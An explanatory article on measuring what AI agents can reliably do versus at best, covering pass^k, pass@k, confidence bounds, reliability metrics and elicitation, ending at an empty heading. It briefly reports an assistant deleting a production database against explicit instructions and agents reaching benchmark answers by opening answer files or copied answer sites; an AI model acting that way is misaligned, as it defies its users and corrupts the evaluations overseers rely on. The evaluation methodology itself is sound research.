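# What AI Systems Can Reliably Do, What They Can Do at Best, and What the Public Believes

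## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

AI researchers use "capability" to mean what an AI system is able to do, and "evaluation" to mean the work of finding out. The systems discussed here run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of text. Some only hold conversations. Others, called agents, also operate software, and can take many steps towards a goal by reading files, querying databases and running code. People who have watched these systems closely disagree about how good they are, partly because they use the word "can" in different ways.

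In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla, wrote that OpenAI's free voice assistant would fumble very simple questions in clips shared on Instagram, while the company's paid coding agent, Codex, would work for an hour on its own and restructure an entire code base. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the post on his weblog, added that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, from the time of GPT-4o, which he suspected many people did not realise. The clips and the coding work therefore came from two different systems, and neither is much of a guide to what the other can do. But according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a blog post that quotes his later remarks, Karpathy also drew this contrast within a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, which could reorganise a hundred thousand lines of code and yet told him to walk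 to a car wash.

### What a test actually tests

A language model on its own only takes a list of tokens (small pieces of text) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the list and repeats the process. The draw is usually random, so the same request can produce different replies. A small early difference tends to grow because every later token depends on the ones before it. For example, an agent that looks up a customer by surname in one run and by order number in the next may see different records and make different decisions.

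In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, every run of a task starts from the same instructions and the same database, and a second language model plays the customer. The random sampling of messages on both sides is enough to make some runs succeed and others fail. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on ten runs of each of 500 tasks, measures the exact token at which two runs diverge. It also criticizes many papers for reporting a single success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely stating how many runs they used.

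A run tests a model together with its harness (the software that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions), its settings and its inference budget (the amount of computation the system may use). The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy's examples of strong systems were models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.6 working inside Codex or Claude Code. A result achieved in a harness may not hold for the model outside it.

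The definition of a score can include the budget. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), measures how likely an agent is to succeed at least once in k attempts when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction with its surroundings. An agent may fail a task at T = 5 and solve it at T = 50, so whether it "can" do the task depends on T.

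### Floor, average and frontier

The floor is the performance a user can count on across repeated runs with ordinary wording and conditions. The average is the share of all runs that succeed, which is what most people mean when they quote a score. The frontier is the best performance the system can reach with good tools, good instructions and enough computation.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") to measure how reliably a system succeeds. It is the probability that all of k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure from research on code generation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, also averaged over tasks. If a system solves a given task with probability p, and the runs are independent, that task contributes p^k to pass^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k. At k = 1, both measures equal the average success rate. As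 k grows, pass^k falls or stays level, while pass@k rises or stays level.

In practice p is unknown, so evaluators run the task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. That share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. They estimate pass@k as the share of groups that contain at least one success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For example, three successes in four runs give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, and a pass@2 of 100%, because every pair of runs includes at least one success.

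Two agents with the same average score on a benchmark can perform very differently on individual tasks. In a hypothetical case, agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task half the time.

| | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

B's chance of eight successes in a row is 0.5 to the eighth power, or 1 in 256. Its chance of eight failures in a row is the same, so it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Which agent is more useful depends on the job. An airline that can work out which requests A handles can send those to A and keep the others for its staff. Sorting requests doesn't help with B, because it has a 50% chance of success on every one. But B is much more useful to a programmer who has good automatic tests for her code,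 because she can run it eight times and keep a version that passes. Without the tests, the 99.6% is of little use to her, because she can't tell which attempt is right.

Real systems fall between A and B. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They reset the records before each attempt so that runs could not affect each other, and counted an attempt as a success only if it left the records correct, with no stray changes. Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, averaged 51.70%, close to the 50% of the invented agents. Its pass^20 was 10.93% and its pass@20 was 89.35%. It therefore solved about a tenth of the tasks every time and another tenth never, while its results on the remaining 78% or so varied from run to run, which puts it much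 nearer to B. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.50%, with a pass^20 of 47.53%. The averages barely show how much more consistent it was than Qwen3.8-27B. Roughly seven in ten of its successful runs came from tasks that it solved all 20 times, compared with about two in ten for Qwen3.8-27B.

The same distinction helps explain a drop in a score. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) works through an invented example in which a model attempts ten tasks four times each. At first, it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none. Under harder conditions, it might solve six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none. It would then no longer solve three of the original nine, but it would be as reliable as before on the other six. Or it might still solve each of the nine tasks on some attempts but none on every attempt, which would make it unreliable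 on all nine. The average score could be 60% in either case, but the remedies would differ.

The measures pass^k and pass@k imperfectly capture what a system can do reliably and what it can do at best. A high pass^k shows that a system succeeds repeatedly on the same request under the same test conditions, but users word their requests differently and leave out details. Pass@k describes only one configuration of a system, and a better harness or further training might raise it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what a system will achieve after training.

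A system can also succeed by luck. A program that picks at random among four answers to a multiple-choice question has a pass@20 of 99.7%, meaning that it will almost certainly be right at least once in 20 attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* treats pass@k at large k as a sign of whether a system can ever produce a correct answer, which makes sense if correct answers are very hard to hit by chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success within a computing budget to exceed a stated threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. Only this stricter rule makes sense for tasks with a short list of possible answers. For a long mathematical proof or a working program, even one correct result in a thousand attempts is hard to attribute to chance.

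### Two meanings of "lower bound"

Evaluators and users mean different things by a lower bound on what an AI system can do. Suppose an agent finds a serious security flaw in one run out of fifty. For an evaluator who worries about misuse, that run is a lower bound on the best the system can do, because it shows that the system can do at least this much and a more determined effort may get more out of it. For a user who wants the flaw found every time, the lower bound is the performance she can depend on, which is close to zero when the agent succeeds only 2% of the time.

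The field's terms add to the confusion. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes pass^k as "a pessimistic bound" on a model's capabilities, which is close to the user's sense of what a model can do. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) calls the share of tasks with at least one success in three runs the "capability ceiling", and the share with success in all three the "reliability floor". But a fourth run might succeed where three had failed, and a better harness might raise the success rate further. For an evaluator who wants to know the most a system can do, the "capability ceiling" is therefore another lower bound.

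### What a success shows and what a failure shows

The evaluator's usage relies on success being stronger evidence than failure. A genuine success shows that the task is possible for that configuration under those conditions, even if every later attempt fails. A failure shows only that the configuration failed that time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, because the model may have been unlucky, the question may have been ambiguous, or the scoring program may have misread a correct answer. Repeating the item helps rule out bad luck, but only slowly. Eight failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a success rate as high as 31%. Repetition does not help when the question is ambiguous.

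An apparent success may not be genuine. The answer may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have guessed it. Scoring programs can also be too lenient or too strict. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark can be too lenient. Its scoring program mainly checks the final state of the database, so an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's rules by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

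For the floor, by contrast, one failure on an ordinary request is enough to prove that a user cannot count on success every time, while one success proves very little. A clip of a voice assistant fumbling an easy question shows that the assistant sometimes gets such questions wrong, but not how often, and it is almost no evidence about the best that the company's systems can do.

### Competence and performance

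Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, they distinguish competence, the knowledge a creature or system has, from performance, what it does when it needs that knowledge. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the mistake is a failure of performance but not of competence. Someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge, so that is a failure of both.

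To tell such cases apart, researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Firestone describes one case where the ability then appeared and one where it did not. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, which they only had to watch, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as though surprised. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they also have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure is stronger evidence of a real inability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

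Firestone was writing about programs that classify images, which often have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people can answer however they like. The lesson also applies to language models, since an awkward answer format or a missing tool can make a model fail at something it would otherwise do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which incidental demands of a task masked what models could do. Performance still matters alongside competence, because a customer who wants a refund depends on what the system actually does.

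Competence is also hard to define for a model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present, and considers what "present" might mean. It could mean that the model gives the right outputs for a stated set of inputs, such as all sums of two three-digit numbers. It could also mean that the model contains a mechanism that performs addition, even if that mechanism is never active, in which case a model might have an ability that no user ever sees.

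On one longstanding philosophical account of ability, a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. A version for language models replaces trying with something testable. It holds that a model can do a task if there are some conditions (a prompt, a harness, a sampling method) in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. Requiring an attempt excludes accidental successes. If a prompt orders the model to reply "91" to everything and then asks for 48 plus 43, the correct reply is not evidence that the model can add. Changing 48 to 49 tests this, since the model will change its answer if it is adding but not if it is obeying the order. Rewording the question should not change the answer if the model is adding. A model that refuses to write a computer virus has not attempted the task, so the refusal does not show whether it could.

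If "can" means that "there are some conditions" under which a model succeeds, no experiment can prove that a model can't do something, because nobody can try every prompt. Whenever a model fails, an enthusiast can reply that it would have succeeded with a suitable prompt. Worse, for almost any question, a prompt that contains the answer will work.

Whoever claims a capability should state the conditions. A sceptic can check, and possibly refute, the claim that "this model, in this harness, with this prompt and at most ten attempts, solves at least 80% of tasks of this kind". A negative result is just as limited, because it shows only that the model failed within that budget, and someone with more money or patience might get further. The prompt must not supply the answer, and neither may a person who picks the correct output out of twenty. Guidance can be hard to distinguish from part of the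 answer. An instruction to check the customer's membership tier first is guidance if the company gives it for every request. If an engineer added it after watching the agent fail on one request, it is part of the solution to that request, and trying the same prompt on requests the engineer has not seen would show how much the agent contributed.

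## How to estimate the performance a user can count on

An airline that wants an agent to change bookings without supervision needs to know how often the agent will handle the airline's customers' requests correctly. Its engineers draw a random sample of past requests and run the agent several times on each. They repeat the test with the requests reworded and with faults in the booking software, and record how much harm each failure would have done. They report a lower confidence bound, a figure the true success rate is unlikely to fall below.

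The sample has to come from the work the agent will do. Engineers who choose requests by hand tend to pick clear ones, and a public benchmark may contain no group bookings even if the airline handles dozens a day. The engineers also need to define success before they see any results, and to restore the records after every run.

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

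### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent handles one request correctly ten times out of ten. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would do the same about a third of the time, so the result does not show that the agent always succeeds. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the success rate at which ten out of ten would happen only 5% of the time. If the success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is p^n, so the bound for ten runs is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 0.741. At this confidence level, ten successes in ten runs support a claim that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time, but they do not support a higher minimum.

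The same equation gives the number of runs that a claim requires, which is ln 0.05 / ln p, rounded up.

| Success rate to be supported | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 74% | 10 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Even one failure lowers the success rate that a test can support. Nine successes in ten runs support a success rate of only 61%, and a test that allows for one failure needs 473 runs to support 99%. The engineers should also fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep going until the figures look good, they will sometimes stop on a lucky streak, and the stated confidence will be too high.

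### Why runs of one question say nothing about other questions

If all 299 runs tested a single request, such as moving one passenger's flight by a day, they would show only that the agent almost always handles that request. The agent could still fail every time a family of five wants to cancel one ticket and keep the others, because that request may depend on a rule it misreads. Repeating a request reduces the effect of chance on its measured success rate, but doesn't test the agent on other requests.

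Suppose a test uses T requests, chosen at random, and runs each one K times. The variance of the average score, which measures how much the average would move if the engineers repeated the whole test with new requests, is B/T + W/(TK). B is the variance in success rates between requests, and W is the average variance between runs of the same request. Extra runs shrink only the second term. For an agent like the earlier agent A, which always solves some requests and never solves the others, W is zero, so running each request more than once does not make the average more precise.

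Counting every run as an independent observation can overstate an agent's reliability. If an agent succeeds in all ten runs of each of 30 requests, treating the 300 successes as independent gives a lower bound of 99% on its success rate. But if the agent's results are all-or-nothing on each request, the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 90%. A safe method is to treat each request as one observation, which counts as a pass only if every run succeeds. If 90 of 100 requests pass on all eight runs, the airline can claim with 95% confidence that pass^8, the chance that a new request of the same kind comes out right eight times in a row, is at least 84%.

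Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. If the tester draws tasks at random from one stream, the results give a valid estimate of average performance on that stream, however the model works internally, but not on other streams. Suppose an agent will work in m settings that have nothing in common. Estimating its success rate in every setting to within ε takes a number of tests proportional to m/ε², no fewer than testing each setting separately. Finding only the success rate in the worst setting takes just as many tests, because the tester doesn't know in advance which setting that is.

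If the settings overlap, the tester can use fewer tests by drawing them all from one pool and giving more weight to results on tasks that are more common in the setting of interest. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of tests is then proportional to (1 + V)/ε², where V measures how poorly the best available pool represents the setting it fits worst. V is zero if all the settings are identical and is at most m − 1. An airline whose customers make similar requests by email and by chat could therefore use fewer tests by testing both together, but it would need a separate sample for its cargo business.

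It is much harder to show that a model is right on every task. A model that adds three-digit numbers correctly on all but 81 of the 810,000 possible pairs would get one random question in 10,000 wrong, and a test of 1,000 random sums would miss the flaw about nine times in ten. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some broad classes of model, choosing the questions more cleverly does not solve this problem. If such a model is wrong on M of 2^n possible inputs, a tester who sees only its answers needs on the order of 2^n/M questions to tell it reliably from a perfect one. A black-box test can therefore support the claim that a model is right on at least 99% of similar requests, but usually not the claim that it is right on all of them.

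### Changing the wording and breaking the tools

A bound from repeated runs under identical conditions applies only to those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions change. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine several steps, and 26 tasks from the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero. Results still varied because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. The researchers acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable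 than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

For each task, another model, GPT-4o, then wrote five new versions of the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Such rewordings need checking because they can make a task easier. One of the paper's examples replaces a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands with one about the population of Paris, which removes two of the steps.

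The researchers also changed the format of the data that the agents received, for instance by renaming fields or writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. In another test, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, however, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so the agent meets a lasting fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An airline whose booking system sometimes goes down for an hour would need a harsher test.

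Finally, the researchers recorded what kind of failure occurred. A success rate counts a misspelt folder name and a deleted database equally, as failures. The paper cites a case in which the coding company Replit's assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. GPT-4o checked the record of every run against a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and rated the severity of any errors. An agent can break a rule without visible harm, for example by skipping the identity check for a caller who is the account holder, but an impostor could exploit the same lapse.

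### The twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues compute twelve metrics from these runs and group them under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs |
| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of action types |
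| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with data and tools in a new format |
| | Wording | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
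| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a broken rule |

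Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which measures whether an agent's confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

The consistency score gives outcomes, actions and resources one third of the weight each, and the two action metrics share their third. The robustness score averages its three ratios, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

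Outcome consistency is the part that most directly concerns a user who repeats a request. If an agent succeeds in all five runs, p = 1 and the score is (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1. If it fails in all five, p = 0 and the score is (2 × 0 − 1)² = (−1)² = 1. At p = 0.5 the score is 0. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at both ends. The score therefore measures how much the runs agree, whether they succeed or fail. Even an agent that does nothing has perfect outcome consistency. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the study's scores, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The score therefore can't be treated as a floor on performance without the accuracy beside it.

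With only five runs, the formula also overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent that succeeds on a task half the time should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly. On average, using K runs adds (1 − C)/K to a true consistency of C. According to Princeton University, the researchers wanted to describe the runs they had observed, and the formula is suitable for that. A user who wants to estimate consistency in future runs needs to correct for this increase.

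The researchers corrected this metric after readers found a mistake in the preprint. The earlier formula, set out in Princeton University's *Methodology*, used an estimate of variance that is always too large for pass-or-fail results, so any task on which the runs disagreed scored zero. In effect, it gave the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Using that formula, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper* that outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% for 14 models. The tracker uses the corrected formula and includes newer models, and its range is 0.55 to 0.87. The two ranges are not comparable, so the higher scores are not evidence of progress.

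Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from overall reliability, and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide rare disasters. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks, and no other violations, scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including this score in the average would raise the agent's overall reliability. But the separate score still averages over tasks, so an agent that commits a low-severity violation on 8% of tasks scores 0.98, slightly worse than the agent that causes a disaster once in a hundred tasks. An airline would therefore also need to read the list of severe violations.

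### What the 15 models did

All the models had inconsistent outcomes, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computation varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

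Most models were robust to tool faults and new data formats, though the fault test was mild. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because the tasks differ. In a booking system only a few sequences of actions make sense, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can send the agent on a different search.

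Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude family. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence barely separated their successes from their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better than chance. With most of the models, if the airline let the agent act only on requests where it reported high confidence, the agent's success rate would hardly rise.

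Recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Severe violations were rare, and the most common problem on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement of the transcripts, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The paper's main claim is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Whether this is true depends partly on what the reliability score includes. One can check the claim roughly by comparing the tracker's figures for the five least and five most accurate agents. The last column shows the gap between the two groups as a share of the distance to a perfect score.

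| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Share of shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 53% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 20% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% |

In raw points, accuracy differs by 44 between the groups and no dimension of reliability differs by more than 25, so the overall reliability score trails accuracy however the dimensions are weighted. But robustness starts at 0.90 and has little room to rise. As a share of the possible gain, robustness and predictability come fairly close to accuracy, and only consistency is far behind. By this measure, the overall score's lag depends on the weights, and would be small if all the weight were on predictability but very large if it were all on consistency.

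The choice of metrics within a dimension also matters. Many users don't care in what order an agent does things as long as the booking is right. Outcome consistency alone closes 35% of its shortfall, compared with 20% for consistency as a whole, but that is still about half as much as accuracy closes. Predictability partly measures accuracy. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its Brier score, as the study defines it, equals its accuracy. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness.

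Part of the lag also follows from the definition of consistency. Suppose a new model solves a hard task half the time where its predecessor always failed. A user is better off, but outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. It recovers only when the model solves the task nearly every time. While models are starting to sometimes solve many tasks they never solved before, their consistency can stagnate even as pass^k, which counts only successes, rises. The researchers say they designed the metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically count as gains in reliability. That is reasonable for studying the nature of failures, but it makes the lag weaker evidence about the performance a user can count on.

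Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their metrics are partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. They also accept that unpredictable errors might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, but they estimate this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised work with high stakes. Reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

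The benchmarks limit the conclusion further, because reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, and each ran in a single harness. The samples are also too small to establish a very high success rate. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would show only that an agent succeeds on at least 89% of such tasks, and a perfect score on the 165 GAIA questions would show at least 98%. Agents' results clearly vary a good deal between runs, but the size of the reliability lag is much less certain and depends mostly on how one weighs consistency.

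### Why an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) examines why agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing are inconsistent. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in ordinary software, GPT-5 running in a harness called Agent S3 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers tested whether the inconsistency came from randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions or changes in the agent's plan.

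Randomness was only part of the problem. The researchers removed it from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and making the servers' calculations repeatable. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. A model that always makes the same choice also repeats its mistakes, and a slight difference on the screen can still lead it to act differently. Making each agent reuse one plan it had written before starting reversed most of Qwen's decline but did not consistently help the others.

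The researchers ran their other tests on stronger models. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs, then refined once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
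| Original instructions, with feedback and retries | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Cosmetic changes that didn't alter the task significantly reduced Claude's consistency. An airline that tests an agent ten times on the same screen may therefore overestimate the performance users can count on.

Clearer instructions helped all three models, GPT-5 the most. OSWorld's instructions sometimes have several reasonable readings, but the scoring program accepts only one, so an agent can fail by choosing another. The researchers consulted the scoring program to write the clearer versions, so the improvement shows how much of the inconsistency came from unclear success criteria. A user who leaves out the same details can only count on performance closer to that in the first row.

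Feedback during the task raised the figures further for all three models. After a failed attempt, a model playing the user explained how the result differed from what the user wanted, and the agent could try again up to five times. Some of the gain came from the retries alone. When the agent was told only that it had failed, GPT-5 reached 55.7% and Kimi 49.6%, compared with 63.2% and 63.4% when it also got an explanation. But in both cases someone had to notice the failure, and a customer who doesn't know that the refund is wrong won't ask for a second attempt.

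To test the effect of planning, the researchers gave each agent a plan drawn from its own earlier successes and failures on the task. GPT-5 improved with each round. Kimi improved in the first round and declined slightly in the second. Claude fell at first from 67.3% to 63.2%, then nearly recovered. The researchers suspect that the program that wrote the plans missed part of what had happened, because Claude often works through code, whose effects do not appear on the screen. The experiment relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded. A company could make plans this way for frequent requests that its staff have already checked, but not for a request that is new to the agent.

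### How faulty test items hide the floor

A high success rate is hard to measure if the test itself contains mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of which have the wrong answer in the answer key, and a system answers 99% of the questions correctly. The system makes about 10 real errors, and the scoring program rejects about 20 correct answers. The system therefore scores 97%, and about two-thirds of its recorded failures come from mistakes in the answer key. If the next version is right 99.9% of the time, its real errors fall from about 10 to 1, but its score rises only to 97.9%. The same 20 mistakes would matter little for a system that is right half the time, because it would make about 500 real errors.

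Wrong answer keys make the bounds from repeated runs unusable as well. To support a success rate of 99%, an agent must pass 299 tasks without a failure. If 2% of tasks have a wrong key, the chance that a random set of 299 contains none is about 1 in 400, so even a perfect agent would almost certainly fail the test. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because the scoring program rejects the correct answer every time. The task looks like one the agent consistently can't do, and raises the agent's outcome consistency.

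Such errors can be far more common than 2%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. All the agents were more accurate on the clean tasks than on the full set. Predictability improved more than any other dimension of reliability, because the faulty tasks had made agents look overconfident when they were confident and correct. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. The paper also cites Vendrow and colleagues (2025) for the finding that popular benchmarks measure capability but not reliability.

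Mistakes in the harness can also look like failures of the model. While checking their GAIA harness, the Princeton researchers found that the agent had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. If they had run each task five times, the agent would have failed every time, and the model would have seemed unable to read spreadsheets.

The same check found errors in the agents' favour. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, and in many cases they went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark with its answers. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the common copies. Evaluators who read only the failed runs would miss such cases. They would correct runs wrongly scored as failures but not those wrongly scored as successes, so their estimate of the floor would be too high. A random sample of the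 successful runs needs the same scrutiny.

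## How to find the best performance a system can reach

To find a system's frontier, engineers improve the test conditions until the results stop getting better, which researchers call elicitation. When they want to know the floor, they keep the conditions ordinary and look for failures. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with a model needs elicitation, because testing the model with plain questions and a small budget can make it look much weaker than it is.

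*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual methods for getting the best performance from a model. Testers can ask the model to plan, or to break a task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line or access to the internet. They can build a harness that makes it review and revise its work, let it write several answers and choose the best, or have several copies criticise one another. According to AISI, research suggests that such methods can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times the computation. A method that helps one model on one task often doesn't help with a different model or task, so testers have to try many.

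### What a better harness or more training adds

A poor harness can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover, and its scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material before it was lost (known as compaction), the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing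 its own product with settings it chose, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a similar effect with a newer model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Further training can also raise a model's performance, by an amount that depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected the scores of about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. Many were further-trained versions of the same base model. For each amount of computation used in the original training, the paper estimated a score that only the top 2% of further-trained versions exceed. The base models already came close to that score on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but fell far short of it on hard mathematics and on following precise instructions.

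Whether such gains count towards what a model "can do" depends on who will use it. Anyone who can download a model can train it further, so an evaluator who worries about misuse should count them, but a customer who can only send requests to a company's server gets the model as it is. The estimates also reflect only the training people have tried. On mathematics, the best scores for a given amount of original training kept rising as methods improved.

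### Counting repeated attempts

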